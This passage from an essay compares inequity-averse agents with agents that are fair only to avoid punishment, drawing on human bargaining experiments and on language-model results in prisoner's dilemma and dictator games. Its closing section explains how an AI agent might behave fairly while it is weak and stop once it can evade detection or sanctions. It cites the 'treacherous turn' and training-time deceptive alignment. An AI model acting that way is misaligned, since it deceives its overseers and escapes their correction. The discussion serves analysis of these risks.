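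Even a strong penalty may end up as only a small part of a trained agent's reward. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes agents in the same kind of cleaning game. Their intrinsic reward was always negative, but by the end of training it was small compared with the reward from apples. The paper interprets the intrinsic reward as a nudge that helped the population discover cleaning, and cautions against treating it as a pure taste for altruism.

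### What later work has changed

Wang and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the original one, stopped setting the weights by hand. They gave agents a small neural network that converted everyone's recent rewards into an intrinsic reward, and evolved this network over time. When each agent had its own reward network and met random partners, the agents evolved to be selfish and did no better in Cleanup than agents without a reward network. The researchers then made all five players in a game share a reward network and selected networks by the group's total reward. These agents performed as well as those with hand-set inequity aversion.

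The evolved preferences also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding, which is closer to altruism than to a dislike of inequality. In Harvest, they seemed to need more complicated preferences. This difference makes it less likely that one pair of weights will suit every situation.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that gain utility when others do well and also prefer equal rewards. These agents consider future rewards rather than past ones, because Hughes and colleagues had listed reliance on past outcomes as a weakness in games with a lot of chance. Wei and colleagues report higher total rewards and more equality than with inequity aversion alone. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents that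 compared expected rewards generally did worse than agents that compared past ones, probably because they first had to learn to predict rewards accurately.

The formula also ignores how people came to have what they have. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023) reviews how merit and luck affect people's views about who should get what, and the original formula has no term for either. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) addresses part of this by having each agent estimate how different its surroundings would be if another agent had been absent. The agent then multiplies the other's reward by that estimate before comparing rewards. The paper reports 54 per cent more total reward than inequity aversion in Cleanup and 39 per cent more in Harvest. However, the method shrinks the apparent reward of agents that contributed little,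 so others become more guilt-driven towards them. People who think contributors deserve more would probably want the opposite.

Demir and colleagues found a more basic problem when agents differ. In one version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. The low earners fell behind even when they behaved well, and their envy penalty became so large that they stopped moving, leaving the high earners to collect the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues corrected this by comparing how well each agent was doing relative to its own range of rewards. Both types then cooperated, but the agents no longer aimed for equal outcomes.

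### Guilt with or without envy

A designer who copies the human motive whole copies envy as well as guilt, and an envious agent may pay to make people worse off. Suppose that an agent is behind someone and can spend c to take f away from them, with the other person still ahead afterwards. Its own payoff drops by c, and the gap narrows by f − c. The agent gains utility if α(f − c) is greater than c, or

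f / c > 1 + 1/α

With the average human envy weight of 0.467, the agent would spend a dollar whenever doing so cost the other person more than about 3.14 dollars. In the ultimatum game, for example, it would reject an offer of 20 dollars out of 100, because giving up 20 dollars takes 80 from the proposer. But the rule would apply equally to a customer who had negotiated well or a colleague with a higher salary, because the formula includes the size of the gap and not how it arose.

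Guilt about being ahead can keep an agent from acting on envy, depending on the weights. An agent that is one apple behind a single other player would be 48 ahead after imposing the fine from Hughes and colleagues' games. With the human averages, staying behind lowers its reward by 0.467, while fining lowers it by 1 plus a guilt penalty of about 15.9, so the agent would not impose the fine. If an agent combined the two weights that Hughes and colleagues reported, staying behind would lower its reward by 5 and fining would lower it by only 1 + 2.4 = 3.4, so it would impose the fine. These figures cover a single step. Later steps would favor the fine more, because the initial loss of 1 doesn't recur and both penalties fade at the same rate.

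Dropping envy removes this reason to punish but doesn't change the result for an unpunished proposer, whose choice depends only on whether β is above one half. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) used this version as a comparison in Cleanup, with an envy weight of 0 and a guilt weight of 0.05. For an agent that divides money or goods among people, guilt alone seems the better starting point, since its job is to treat them fairly and it has little need to defend its own share.

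The case is weaker when the agent is the one receiving offers. With α = 0, the responder's threshold is zero, so the agent accepts any positive offer and gives proposers no reason to make a better one. If it represents a person, that person loses out. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that their guilt-driven agents are quite exploitable and that a large proportion of the population must share the motive for it to work. Guilt did little in Harvest, where envy and fines protected the apples.

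A designer could instead let the agent refuse any deal below a minimum chosen by the person it represents, without making the agent dislike other people's gains. That would preserve some of the bargaining power that envy provides. The agent would still give up money to punish an unfair offer, but only in situations that the person had approved.

An agent without envy offers an equal split if its guilt weight is above one half, and every responder in Fehr and Schmidt's model accepts that offer. If the weight is lower, the agent prefers to keep more, so it has to predict which offers an envious responder will reject, as an anticipating agent does. With a guilt weight of 0.25 and the responders in the table, its best offer is 44 per cent, compared with one third for an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

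## How to tell the two motives apart

A fair offer doesn't reveal the motive behind it. In the worked example, responders' chance of accepting rises in a straight line with the offer until everyone accepts at 0.4. Suppose three proposers know this curve and differ only in their guilt weight. The one with a weight of 0 is an anticipating agent.

| Guilt weight | Offer if the responder can reject | Offer if the responder can't reject |
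|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A weight of 0.25 is too small to change what the agent does. If nobody can reject its offer, keeping everything is worth 0.75 to it, offering 0.4 is worth 0.55, and an equal split is worth 0.5. An agent with a weight of 0.6 ranks these options in the opposite order, with an equal split worth 0.5, an offer of 0.4 worth 0.48, and keeping everything worth 0.4.

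These two games therefore can't distinguish a weak fairness motive from none. A gift of zero in the dictator game shows only that the guilt weight is no higher than one half. A designer who adds a small penalty for inequality and then sees fair offers in ordinary bargaining could easily attribute them to the penalty when they depend on the responders' right to refuse.

Researchers who study people also have trouble telling these motives apart. In *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) analysed only the responders in their experiment, because a proposal reflects both the proposer's own preferences and the proposer's guess about the responder's. To separate these two influences, an experimenter has to change the game so that they lead to different offers.

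### Taking away the veto

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game. When they paid the players real money, about half of the proposers in the ultimatum game offered an even split, while dictators gave only about 20 per cent on average. The difference between the two games was significant, and it remained when the researchers doubled the sum. They concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers.

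Fairness could still be part of the explanation, since people in the dictator game did give something. But an average gift of 20 per cent could mean that everyone gives a fifth, or that two people in five give half and the rest give nothing. Fehr and Schmidt's weights imply the second pattern. An experimenter has to observe the same people with and without the threat of punishment to find out who changes their behaviour and by how much.

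### Threatening the same person

In *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance* (2007), Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues had male students in a brain scanner each divide 100 units of money with an anonymous partner. In some rounds the partner could punish an unfair division, and in others the partner could do nothing. According to Scientific American's *Why the Brain Follows the Rules*, the students gave less than 10 per cent on average when the partner could not punish them and close to half when the partner could.

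Students who scored high on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, a mixture of selfishness and opportunism, changed more than the others. They gave less when they couldn't be punished, were best at avoiding punishment when they could be, and earned the most. They behaved much as an agent built to predict punishment would. Ernst Fehr, the senior researcher, described them in Scientific American's *Crime and Punishment* as "socially intelligent, selfish people".

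In a larger experiment, reported in *Neural signatures of different behavioral types in fairness norm compliance*, Gianotti, Nash and colleagues (2018) had 184 people divide 100 units with a new partner in each of eight rounds. In four rounds, the partner could spend up to 25 units on punishment, and each unit spent took 5 from the proposer. In the other four, the partner could not punish. Using a statistical method that groups people with similar behaviour, the researchers found three types.

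| Type | Proportion of people | Gift without threat | Gift with threat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary compliers | 13.6% | 29.8 | 45.4 | 15.6 |
| Sanction-based compliers | 57.1% | 2.4 | 43.2 | 40.8 |
| Non-compliers | 29.3% | 4.2 | 21.5 | 17.3 |

Earlier studies measured strategic behaviour by the increase between the two gifts. Gianotti and colleagues point out that this makes the fairest people look like the least fair, because neither group changes its gift much. Experimenters therefore need to look at both gifts.

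Even the voluntary compliers gave 50% more when their partners could punish them, so most of their generosity was voluntary but some of it seems to have been strategic. The non-compliers and the sanction-based compliers both gave almost nothing when they could not be punished, so greater selfishness alone does not explain why the non-compliers gave less under threat. The non-compliers gave too little to avoid punishment and earned 18.58 Swiss francs on average, compared with 22.20 for the sanction-based compliers. Recordings of brain activity during a separate task, in which people had to hold back a response, suggested that the non-compliers had less self-control. An artificial agent that aimed only to maximize its money but badly underestimated the chance of punishment would make similar offers, so a low offer under threat can come from poor prediction or poor control as well as from a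 different goal.

The Machiavellianism questionnaire did not distinguish the three types in this larger sample. The researchers learned more from behaviour in the two conditions than from the personality test.

There is also some evidence that the two kinds of compliance work differently in the brain. In *Changing Social Norm Compliance with Noninvasive Brain Stimulation*, Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013) applied a weak electric current to the right lateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain. This changed voluntary fairness and fairness under threat in opposite directions. The result suggests that fairness under threat is not just a stronger form of voluntary fairness, since we would then expect both to change in the same direction.

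### When the threat itself changes the game

Comparing the two conditions assumes that the threat changes only what the proposer expects to lose, but with people it may change more. Gianotti and colleagues' participants gave an average of about 7 units out of 100 without the threat, far below the 28 per cent that Engel found across dictator games. Their game differed from the usual one in several ways, but playing both versions may also have contributed. Scientific American suggests that giving one player complete control of the money, or giving the other the right to punish, changes who has the higher status and therefore what counts as fair. Someone who has just played under threat may take its absence as permission to keep the money.

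A threat of punishment can also fail to raise offers, or even lower them. *Intention Modulates the Effect of Punishment Threat in Norm Enforcement* (2016) suggests that a threat may make people less fair if someone introduced it deliberately. In *Enforcement of Fairness Norms by Punishment*, dictators dividing 10 euros did not demand significantly less when an outsider could punish them severely. The study's explanation is that these dictators were already quite fair, though they demanded about 64 per cent of the money on average, 14 points more than an equal split.

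Neither design has a term for resentment or status, so neither formula would predict that adding a threat makes a person less generous. Such a drop in generosity is not good evidence that the person was selfish all along.

### Weakening the veto by degrees

A tester who wants to detect a weak fairness motive can keep the veto but make it less damaging. For example, each player could still receive a fraction k of their proposed share after a rejection. This is the ordinary ultimatum game when k = 0, but when k = 1 the proposer is in effect a dictator, because a rejection changes nothing.

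If u(s) is the utility of an accepted offer of s, the proposer's expected utility is

u(s) × [F(s) + k(1 − F(s))]

With the same acceptance curve as before, the three agents' best offers are as follows.

| k | Guilt weight 0 | Guilt weight 0.25 | Guilt weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

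The agents with weights of 0 and 0.25 behave identically at both ends of the table but not in between. Giving away another dollar lowers utility by only 50 cents for the agent with the weak motive, because it also narrows the gap. A smaller risk of rejection is therefore enough to keep that agent from lowering its offer.

The table assumes that responders accept at the same rates whatever k is. Real people probably wouldn't, since both they and the proposer lose less when they use a weaker veto. An experimenter testing an artificial agent can avoid this problem by using programmed responders with fixed acceptance rates and telling the agent those rates. Telling agents the rates also prevents differences in their predictions from being mistaken for differences in their motives.

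Human bargaining does seem to respond to a weaker veto, since accepted offers were much lower in the game with two responders described earlier. We would expect strategic proposers to offer less under those rules, but an average can't show how many of them also slightly disliked being ahead.

### Hiding the size of the pie

An experimenter can also keep the veto and change what the responder knows. Suppose there are 100 dollars to divide but the responder believes there are only 40. An offer of 16 dollars then looks like 40 per cent, and if the responder judges it that way, the agents with guilt weights of 0 and 0.25 both offer 16. The agent with a weight of 0.6 still offers 50, because its utility depends on the real gap, not the one the responder sees.

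Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, found that when responders knew the size of the pie, proposers offered more and responders were more likely to reject. Proposers who cared only about the actual gap between the two shares would have had no reason to offer less to responders who didn't know the size of the pie. Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, give a reason why proposers can benefit from hiding it. In the experiments they review, responders rejected offers only if they knew that the offer was a small proportion of the total and that the proposer had chosen it.

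Bohnet and Zeckhauser also told some responders the average offer, which raised offers and rejections about as much as revealing the size of the pie did. They argue that people dislike departures from a norm of equal treatment, and that their results do not fit theories in which people simply dislike earning less or more than those they compare themselves with. So even a proposer who cares about fairness may not care about the differences in earnings that Fehr and Schmidt's formula uses.

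A similar test adds a bystander who receives a share but has no say. An anticipating agent gives the bystander nothing unless it expects the responder to reject on the bystander's behalf. But the agent with a guilt weight (β) of 0.6 also gives the bystander nothing, because the formula averages the guilt penalty over the two other people. Each dollar the agent gives the bystander narrows its gap with the bystander by two dollars and its gap with the responder by only one, so the penalty falls by 1.5β, compared with 2β when there is only one other person. The agent gives the dollar only if β is above two thirds. An agent that shares equally with one powerless person can therefore give a powerless bystander nothing, even though its motive is the same.

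### Villagers who share but rarely punish

The experiments so far suggest that people's fairness depends a good deal on what the other side can do, but it seems to depend on this much less on Yasawa Island in Fiji. In 2003, Henrich and Henrich had 35 pairs of villagers there play the dictator game and then the ultimatum game for *Fairness Without Punishment*. Responders stated in advance which offers they would reject. The researchers ran the same games with first-year students at Emory University in the United States.

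| | Yasawa villagers | Emory students |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift in the dictator game | 35% | 32% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 39% | 41% |
| Responders who reject an offer of nothing | 29% | 100% |
| Responders who reject an offer of 10% | 15% | Over 40% |
| Offer that earns the proposer most | 10% | 30% |

The two groups made similar offers, but the students had much more reason to fear rejection. Among the villagers, an offer of 10 per cent would have earned the proposer 77 per cent of the money on average. An equal split earned only 50 per cent, but 46 per cent of the villagers offered one. An anticipating agent that had learned how these responders behave would have offered 10 per cent.

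The villagers offered only about 4 points more when responders could reject, a difference too small to be statistically reliable with so few pairs. People who gave more in one game also tended to give more in the other, although playing them in succession may have encouraged consistency. When the researchers asked villagers afterwards how much the proposer should give, nearly all said half, including some who had given less.

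Inequity aversion can describe this behaviour, but only with an unusual pair of weights. A responder offered nothing loses nothing by rejecting, and rejection makes the two players' payoffs equal, so anyone with an envy weight above zero should reject. About 70 per cent of the villagers accepted. Those who gave half as dictators behaved as if their guilt weight was at least one half. Henrich and Henrich regard this combination of strong guilt and no envy as possible but very different from what experiments with students usually find. The combination is also close to the design without envy in the previous section.

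Perhaps the villagers did expect punishment, since they live among people they know and may not have believed that the game was anonymous. Henrich and Henrich reply that people who mistake a single game for a continuing relationship should reject low offers more often, to get better ones later, and the villagers rejected fewer than the students. This argument works better for responders than for proposers, who might still have worried about gossip. A third game, in which an outsider could pay to punish proposers, is more relevant to them. If proposers mainly feared punishment, they should have offered more in this game than in the dictator game, but the average offer was lower, at 27 per cent. However, this drop was not statistically significant either.

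Outside the games, the villagers do punish people. They gossip about anyone who repeatedly fails to help with communal work, and that person gets a bad reputation. Other villagers may then steal from the person or burn their crops, and the community makes little effort to find out who did it. The elders can also call a public meeting to admonish the offender. Henrich and Henrich think people who grow up under this system come to want to share equally, and that they carry this preference into a game where none of the sanctions apply. They also think villagers seldom reject offers because the game gives them no way to agree as a group that someone has misbehaved.

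If this is right, punishment can produce a motive that no longer depends on punishment. Removing the veto can show whether a proposer's fairness depends on punishment now, but not how the proposer came to be fair.

### What a rejection reveals

Offers are ambiguous, and rejections may not be a clear measure of fairness either, even though responders give up money when they reject. Many theorists have attributed both these rejections and kindness to fair people to a general preference for fairness. Yamagishi and colleagues (2012) tested whether the two behaviors go together in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*. They had people play the ultimatum game, the dictator game, a trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players chooses whether to cooperate.

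How readily people rejected unfair offers did not correlate with how generously or cooperatively they behaved in the other games. Their answers to questions afterwards suggested that they rejected offers to avoid accepting an inferior position. A person who turns down 20 dollars out of 100 may be willing to offer someone else 20.

This fits Nunnari and Pozzi's view that envy and guilt are separate traits. It also means that training an agent to reject the offers people reject does not teach it to treat others fairly.

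In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses the money but the proposer keeps their own share, so rejecting punishes nobody and makes the outcome more unequal. *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* (2009) notes that people still often reject unfair offers. Neither inequity aversion nor a wish to retaliate can explain these rejections, but a wish to avoid an inferior position might.

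Other rejections depend on what the proposer could have done instead. Nicklisch and Wolff describe an earlier experiment in which 44.4 per cent of responders rejected an unequal offer when the proposer could have offered an equal one. Only 8.9 per cent rejected the same offer when the alternative was even more unequal, and 18 per cent did so when the proposer had no choice. The payoffs were the same in every case, so a formula that contains only payoffs can't explain the differences. Still, the fact that 18 per cent rejected the offer when the proposer had no choice suggests that some people object to the inequality itself.

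Nicklisch and Wolff then designed a game to show what responders want from a rejection. A proposer offered a responder part of 12 euros. A responder who rejected the offer kept a fixed fraction of it (half in one version, a quarter in the other) and could set the proposer's payoff at almost any level at no further cost. An inequity-averse responder would make the two payoffs equal, while under most models of retaliation the responder would leave the proposer with nothing.

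Among the 153 responders, inequity aversion accounted for 16 to 17 per cent of the behaviour and the standard models of retaliation for 18 to 38 per cent, depending on the version. Less than 10 per cent fitted pure self-interest. Many of the others punished lower offers more heavily, leaving the proposer with less, but did not generally make the payoffs equal. The ordinary ultimatum game cannot reveal these differences, because a responder who rejects can only reduce both payoffs to zero.

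### Copying a mixture

"Human fairness" in these games is therefore a mixture of strategy and preference, and the mixture varies between people and between communities. An agent trained to imitate people will copy both the strategy and the preference. Gianotti and colleagues' participants, for example, gave an average of about 37 units when they could be punished and 7 when they could not. An agent that accurately imitated this average behaviour would cut its gifts by more than four fifths once nobody could punish it.

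A designer who wanted to copy only the voluntary compliers would first have to identify them. Under threat of punishment, voluntary compliers gave 45 units on average and sanction-based compliers gave 43, so the designer could hardly tell the two groups apart from records of ordinary bargaining. The designer would need to see what the same people did when their partners could not punish them.

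## What happens when punishment becomes impossible

In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd, usually called Gyges, who finds a gold ring that can make him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen of Lydia, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would behave alike. He argues that people are fair because they can't get away with being unfair, and that anyone strong enough to do wrong safely would be mad to agree to rules against it.

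Glaucon's just man is an anticipating agent. An inequity-averse agent wearing the ring would behave differently than he would, because its penalty for inequality depends on the two payoffs and not on who is watching. A designer can build either kind of agent, whether or not Glaucon is right about people.

### When deterrence holds

Suppose that an unfair act gains an agent g, that other people detect the act with probability p, and that the agent then loses L. The expected loss is p times L, so an anticipating agent stays fair as long as

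g ≤ p × L

If g is 10 and L is 100, the agent is always fair when p is at least 0.1 and always unfair when p is lower, so a drop from 0.11 to 0.09 is enough to switch its behavior completely. The agent acts on its own estimate of p, so it will also be unfair if it wrongly believes nobody is watching.

An inequity-averse agent with a guilt weight above 0.5 won't take 10 from someone who had the same amount as it did, even when p is zero. With a lower weight, the agent needs some threat of punishment, but a smaller chance of it is enough to deter the agent than if it felt no guilt. At a weight of 0.25, for example, the guilt penalty cancels half of the gain, so the agent stays fair until p falls below 0.05 (with L measured as a loss of utility). When p is zero, this agent takes the 10, as it would with no guilt at all.

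Punishment can fail because nobody sees the unfair act, because nobody can do anything about it, or because the interaction is ending. Gyges' ring makes him invisible, which reduces p to zero but leaves L unchanged, since the king would still punish a shepherd he caught. Better monitoring would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help in the dictator game, where L is zero even though the recipient knows exactly what the dictator kept. L also falls to zero for Gyges once he becomes king, because nobody can punish him even if they see what he does.

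When an interaction is ending, people may see that an agent has acted unfairly and want to punish it, but have nothing left to withhold. For example, a partner's threat never to deal with the agent again can't deter it if the two won't meet again anyway.

### How a known ending affects earlier rounds

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player more in that round, whatever the other player does.

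Suppose that two anticipating agents both know they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten there is no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. In round nine, each knows that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens, so neither has anything to gain by cooperating and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every round before it. The agents earn 10 points each, although they could have earned 30 each by cooperating throughout.

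*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves this for a related game in which a donor can give up some of its own payoff to help someone else. Helping in the final round lowers the donor's payoff and earns nothing in return, so a selfish donor refuses. If donors will refuse in every later round anyway, helping now can't improve the donor's future, so a selfish donor refuses now too.

The proof depends on everyone knowing when the game ends and expecting everyone else to reason the same way. People don't behave quite like this. Cooperation often collapses near the end of such games, but *SODE* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents, cites earlier work in which players who kept cooperating made the collapse less severe.

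Doubt about the other player can also delay defection, as Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982). Suppose an agent about to play ten rounds thinks its partner probably always defects but might be a grudge-holder, who cooperates until the agent defects and then never cooperates again.

The agent earns 32 points with a grudge-holder by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, and 14 by defecting from the start. If the partner is a defector, the agent loses only 1 point by trying cooperation in the first round. Cooperating at first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of meeting a grudge-holder is at least 1 in 19. With only two rounds, the chance would have to be at least 1 in 3.

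A selfish partner who understands this has a reason to act like a grudge-holder, so two selfish players can cooperate for most of the game. In the last round a good reputation is no longer useful, so an anticipating agent defects.

### Language models in the last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models from seven developers play 38 games. The prompts gave the rules, the full history of play and the total number of rounds, and labelled the options with neutral letters. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, with five trials of each combination. The nine most capable models played only scripted opponents, with one trial each.

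The most relevant results come from ten-round cooperation games. These include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and several public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated, averaged over these games and all opponents.

| Model | Released | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
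| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like an agent that anticipates punishment and has a reputation to protect. It cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation also dropped to zero, and GPT-4.1's came close. Affonso reports that the Gemini 3 models' explanations also shifted from trust and reputation to strategy and defection.

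GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated. Two anticipating agents that reasoned all the way back from round ten would do the same, but so would a model that treated every round as a separate game.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated slightly more in round ten, the final round, than in round nine. Its earlier decline was probably retaliation, since some of the scripted opponents defect often. It cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round of such games at 10 to 20 per cent. He suggests that Opus 4.6 and similar models value cooperation for its own sake. Claude models can't all do so to the same degree, because Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell by nearly half in the final round.

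An inequity-averse agent could also behave like Opus 4.6. If it expects its partner to cooperate in the last round, defecting earns it 5 points but puts it 5 points ahead of its partner. With a guilt weight above 0.4, it prefers to cooperate, which earns them 3 points each. If it expects its partner to defect, it defects too.

The four versions of the prisoner's dilemma give a lone defector 4, 5, 6 or 7 points, so the guilt weight needed for cooperation in the last round ranges from 0.25 to 0.57. Separate results for each version could roughly show how strong a model's motive is, but the averages in the table don't show this.

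Affonso's paper is a preprint with only one trial per combination, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose percentages for round ten correspond to 0 out of 61 games and 41 out of 72. A bigger limitation is that the most capable models never played people or each other in this study.

A model might also cooperate to the end because it fails to infer why the last round is different. Affonso acknowledges that the experiment can't rule this out, and it does seem to happen in smaller models. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the Qwen 2.5 family in a ten-round public goods game. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, responded to whether the game had a fixed end, contributing between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens out of 20 when it didn't. But when the prompt pointed out the final round, the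 model contributed its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested.

Teo concludes that these models recall a way of playing that suits the type of game, rather than reasoning backwards from the game's end. They are much smaller than the models that defected in round ten, and Teo suggests that backward reasoning may appear only in larger models. The experiment shows that a model can cooperate in the last round because it hasn't reasoned backwards, but it doesn't show that this is why Opus 4.6 cooperates.

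A tester could investigate this by also running the game without revealing the number of rounds. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) hid the length of a 15-round prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent to the end. If a model defects in the last round only when told the length of the game, the known ending explains the defection. If it cooperates either way, the tester can ask it before its last move whether it could still lose anything by defecting. If it correctly answers no and then cooperates, it is not cooperating because it overlooked the ending.

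More recent evidence suggests that the differences between models are real. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o played the last round much as they had played earlier rounds. The newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can reason at length before they answer, ranged from sustained cooperation to systematic defection in the last round.

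de Melo and colleagues also gave the newer models a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, and they cooperated almost every time. These models can evidently tell when cooperation pays, so a failure to understand the payoffs is not a good explanation for cooperation that lasts to the end. Failing to consider the ending remains possible.

### Language models as dictators

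The dictator game should be a simpler test, because the recipient never gets to act. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had eight models each play the game 100 times, dividing 100 points with a partner who had none. They compared four models that answer directly with four counterparts that reason first. All eight date from 2024 or early 2025.

| Developer | Model that answers directly | Average share given | Model that reasons first | Average share given |
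|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 49.6% | o1 | 42.0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 48.8% | R1 | 27.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | The same model with extended thinking | 32.1% |

The reasoning version gave less in every pair, but even the smallest share, from DeepSeek-R1, was about what human dictators give on average.

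OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16 per cent of its games, so, given its overall average, its gifts in the other games must have averaged half. DeepSeek-R1's gifts had a standard deviation of only about 4 points, so most were close to 28 per cent. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts equal shares or nothing, so it could describe a mixture like o1's but not R1's steady gift of about a quarter.

Reasoning itself seems to cause at least some of the decline. In a separate one-shot public goods experiment, GPT-4o cooperated in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when Li and Shirado made it work through 15 steps of reasoning first.

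It is less clear what the reasoning changed. The dictator game prompt described "future interaction" as uncertain, so an anticipating agent might have given something in case it met its partner again. Longer reasoning may lead a model to treat this risk as small or to give less weight to fairness, and either change would lower the averages. A prompt that clearly ruled out later contact would test the motive better.

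Sharing in the dictator game also doesn't guarantee cooperation in other games. DeepSeek-V3 gave away nearly half its points as a dictator but cooperated in only 3 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. An inequity-averse agent might behave this way if it expected its partner to defect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking gave less as a dictator but cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

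Small changes in wording can affect the gifts as well. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with ten neutral versions of the instructions. Most models usually chose an equal split, and when they didn't, they tended to give away more than half. Neither design explains gifts of more than half, since even an inequity-averse agent wouldn't go beyond an equal split.

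The researchers also changed the system prompt (the background instructions a developer gives a model), and some longer versions made several models more generous. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), offering multiple-choice answers changed four models' choices in about half of the behavioural games, which included the dictator game.

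A designer can't assume that a model has a stable dislike of inequality if its generosity depends on the name of a currency. But all the models in these dictator games came out before the middle of 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how the newest ones would divide the money.

### When an agent becomes more powerful

In a game, the experimenter decides whether anyone can punish the agent. Outside a game, the agent may be able to influence whether it can be punished, which is an argument against relying on deterrence for advanced AI systems.

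1. An anticipating agent is fair only while the gain from unfairness is no greater than the expected punishment.
2. The gain, the chance of detection and the size of the sanction all depend partly on how powerful the agent is compared with the people it deals with.
3. A more capable agent can usually gain more by being unfair, hide it better and protect itself better from sanctions.
4. People's ability to detect and punish unfairness may not grow as quickly.
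5. The agent may therefore reach a point at which it stops being fair, even though its goals haven't changed.

Suppose an agent would gain 10 by acting unfairly, the chance of detection is 0.5 and the sanction is 100. The expected loss is 50, so the agent appears safely deterred. If its abilities grow until the gain has doubled and both the chance of detection and the sanction have halved, the gain is 20 and the expected loss is 12.5, so the agent acts unfairly. Any two of these changes would have left it acting fairly, so someone watching only its behaviour would see nothing unusual until the third.

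Safety researchers have made this argument about AI systems with many kinds of goals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough that people can't stop it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a system that behaves well during training because it expects its trainers to modify it otherwise. This strategy makes sense only if the system expects the threat of modification to end, either because training finishes, much like a game with a known last round, or because of something the system does, much as Gyges took the throne.

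The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because institutions can change each part of the condition, so people needn't rely on their individual ability to punish. Courts or trading platforms can require an agent to leave a deposit with a third party, so that it has something to lose even if nobody could take anything from it later. Auditors can raise the chance of detection, and customers can divide a large deal into small stages so that the agent gains little by cheating at any one of them. If future customers can see an agent's record, an agent that cheats in its last deal with one person can still lose business with others.

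Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that without new laws, humans and AI systems with conflicting goals could be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides would then profit from continued trade and lose those profits in a conflict.

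An institution can only deter agents that are subject to it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven language-model agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, the agents chose between an institution whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members could not.

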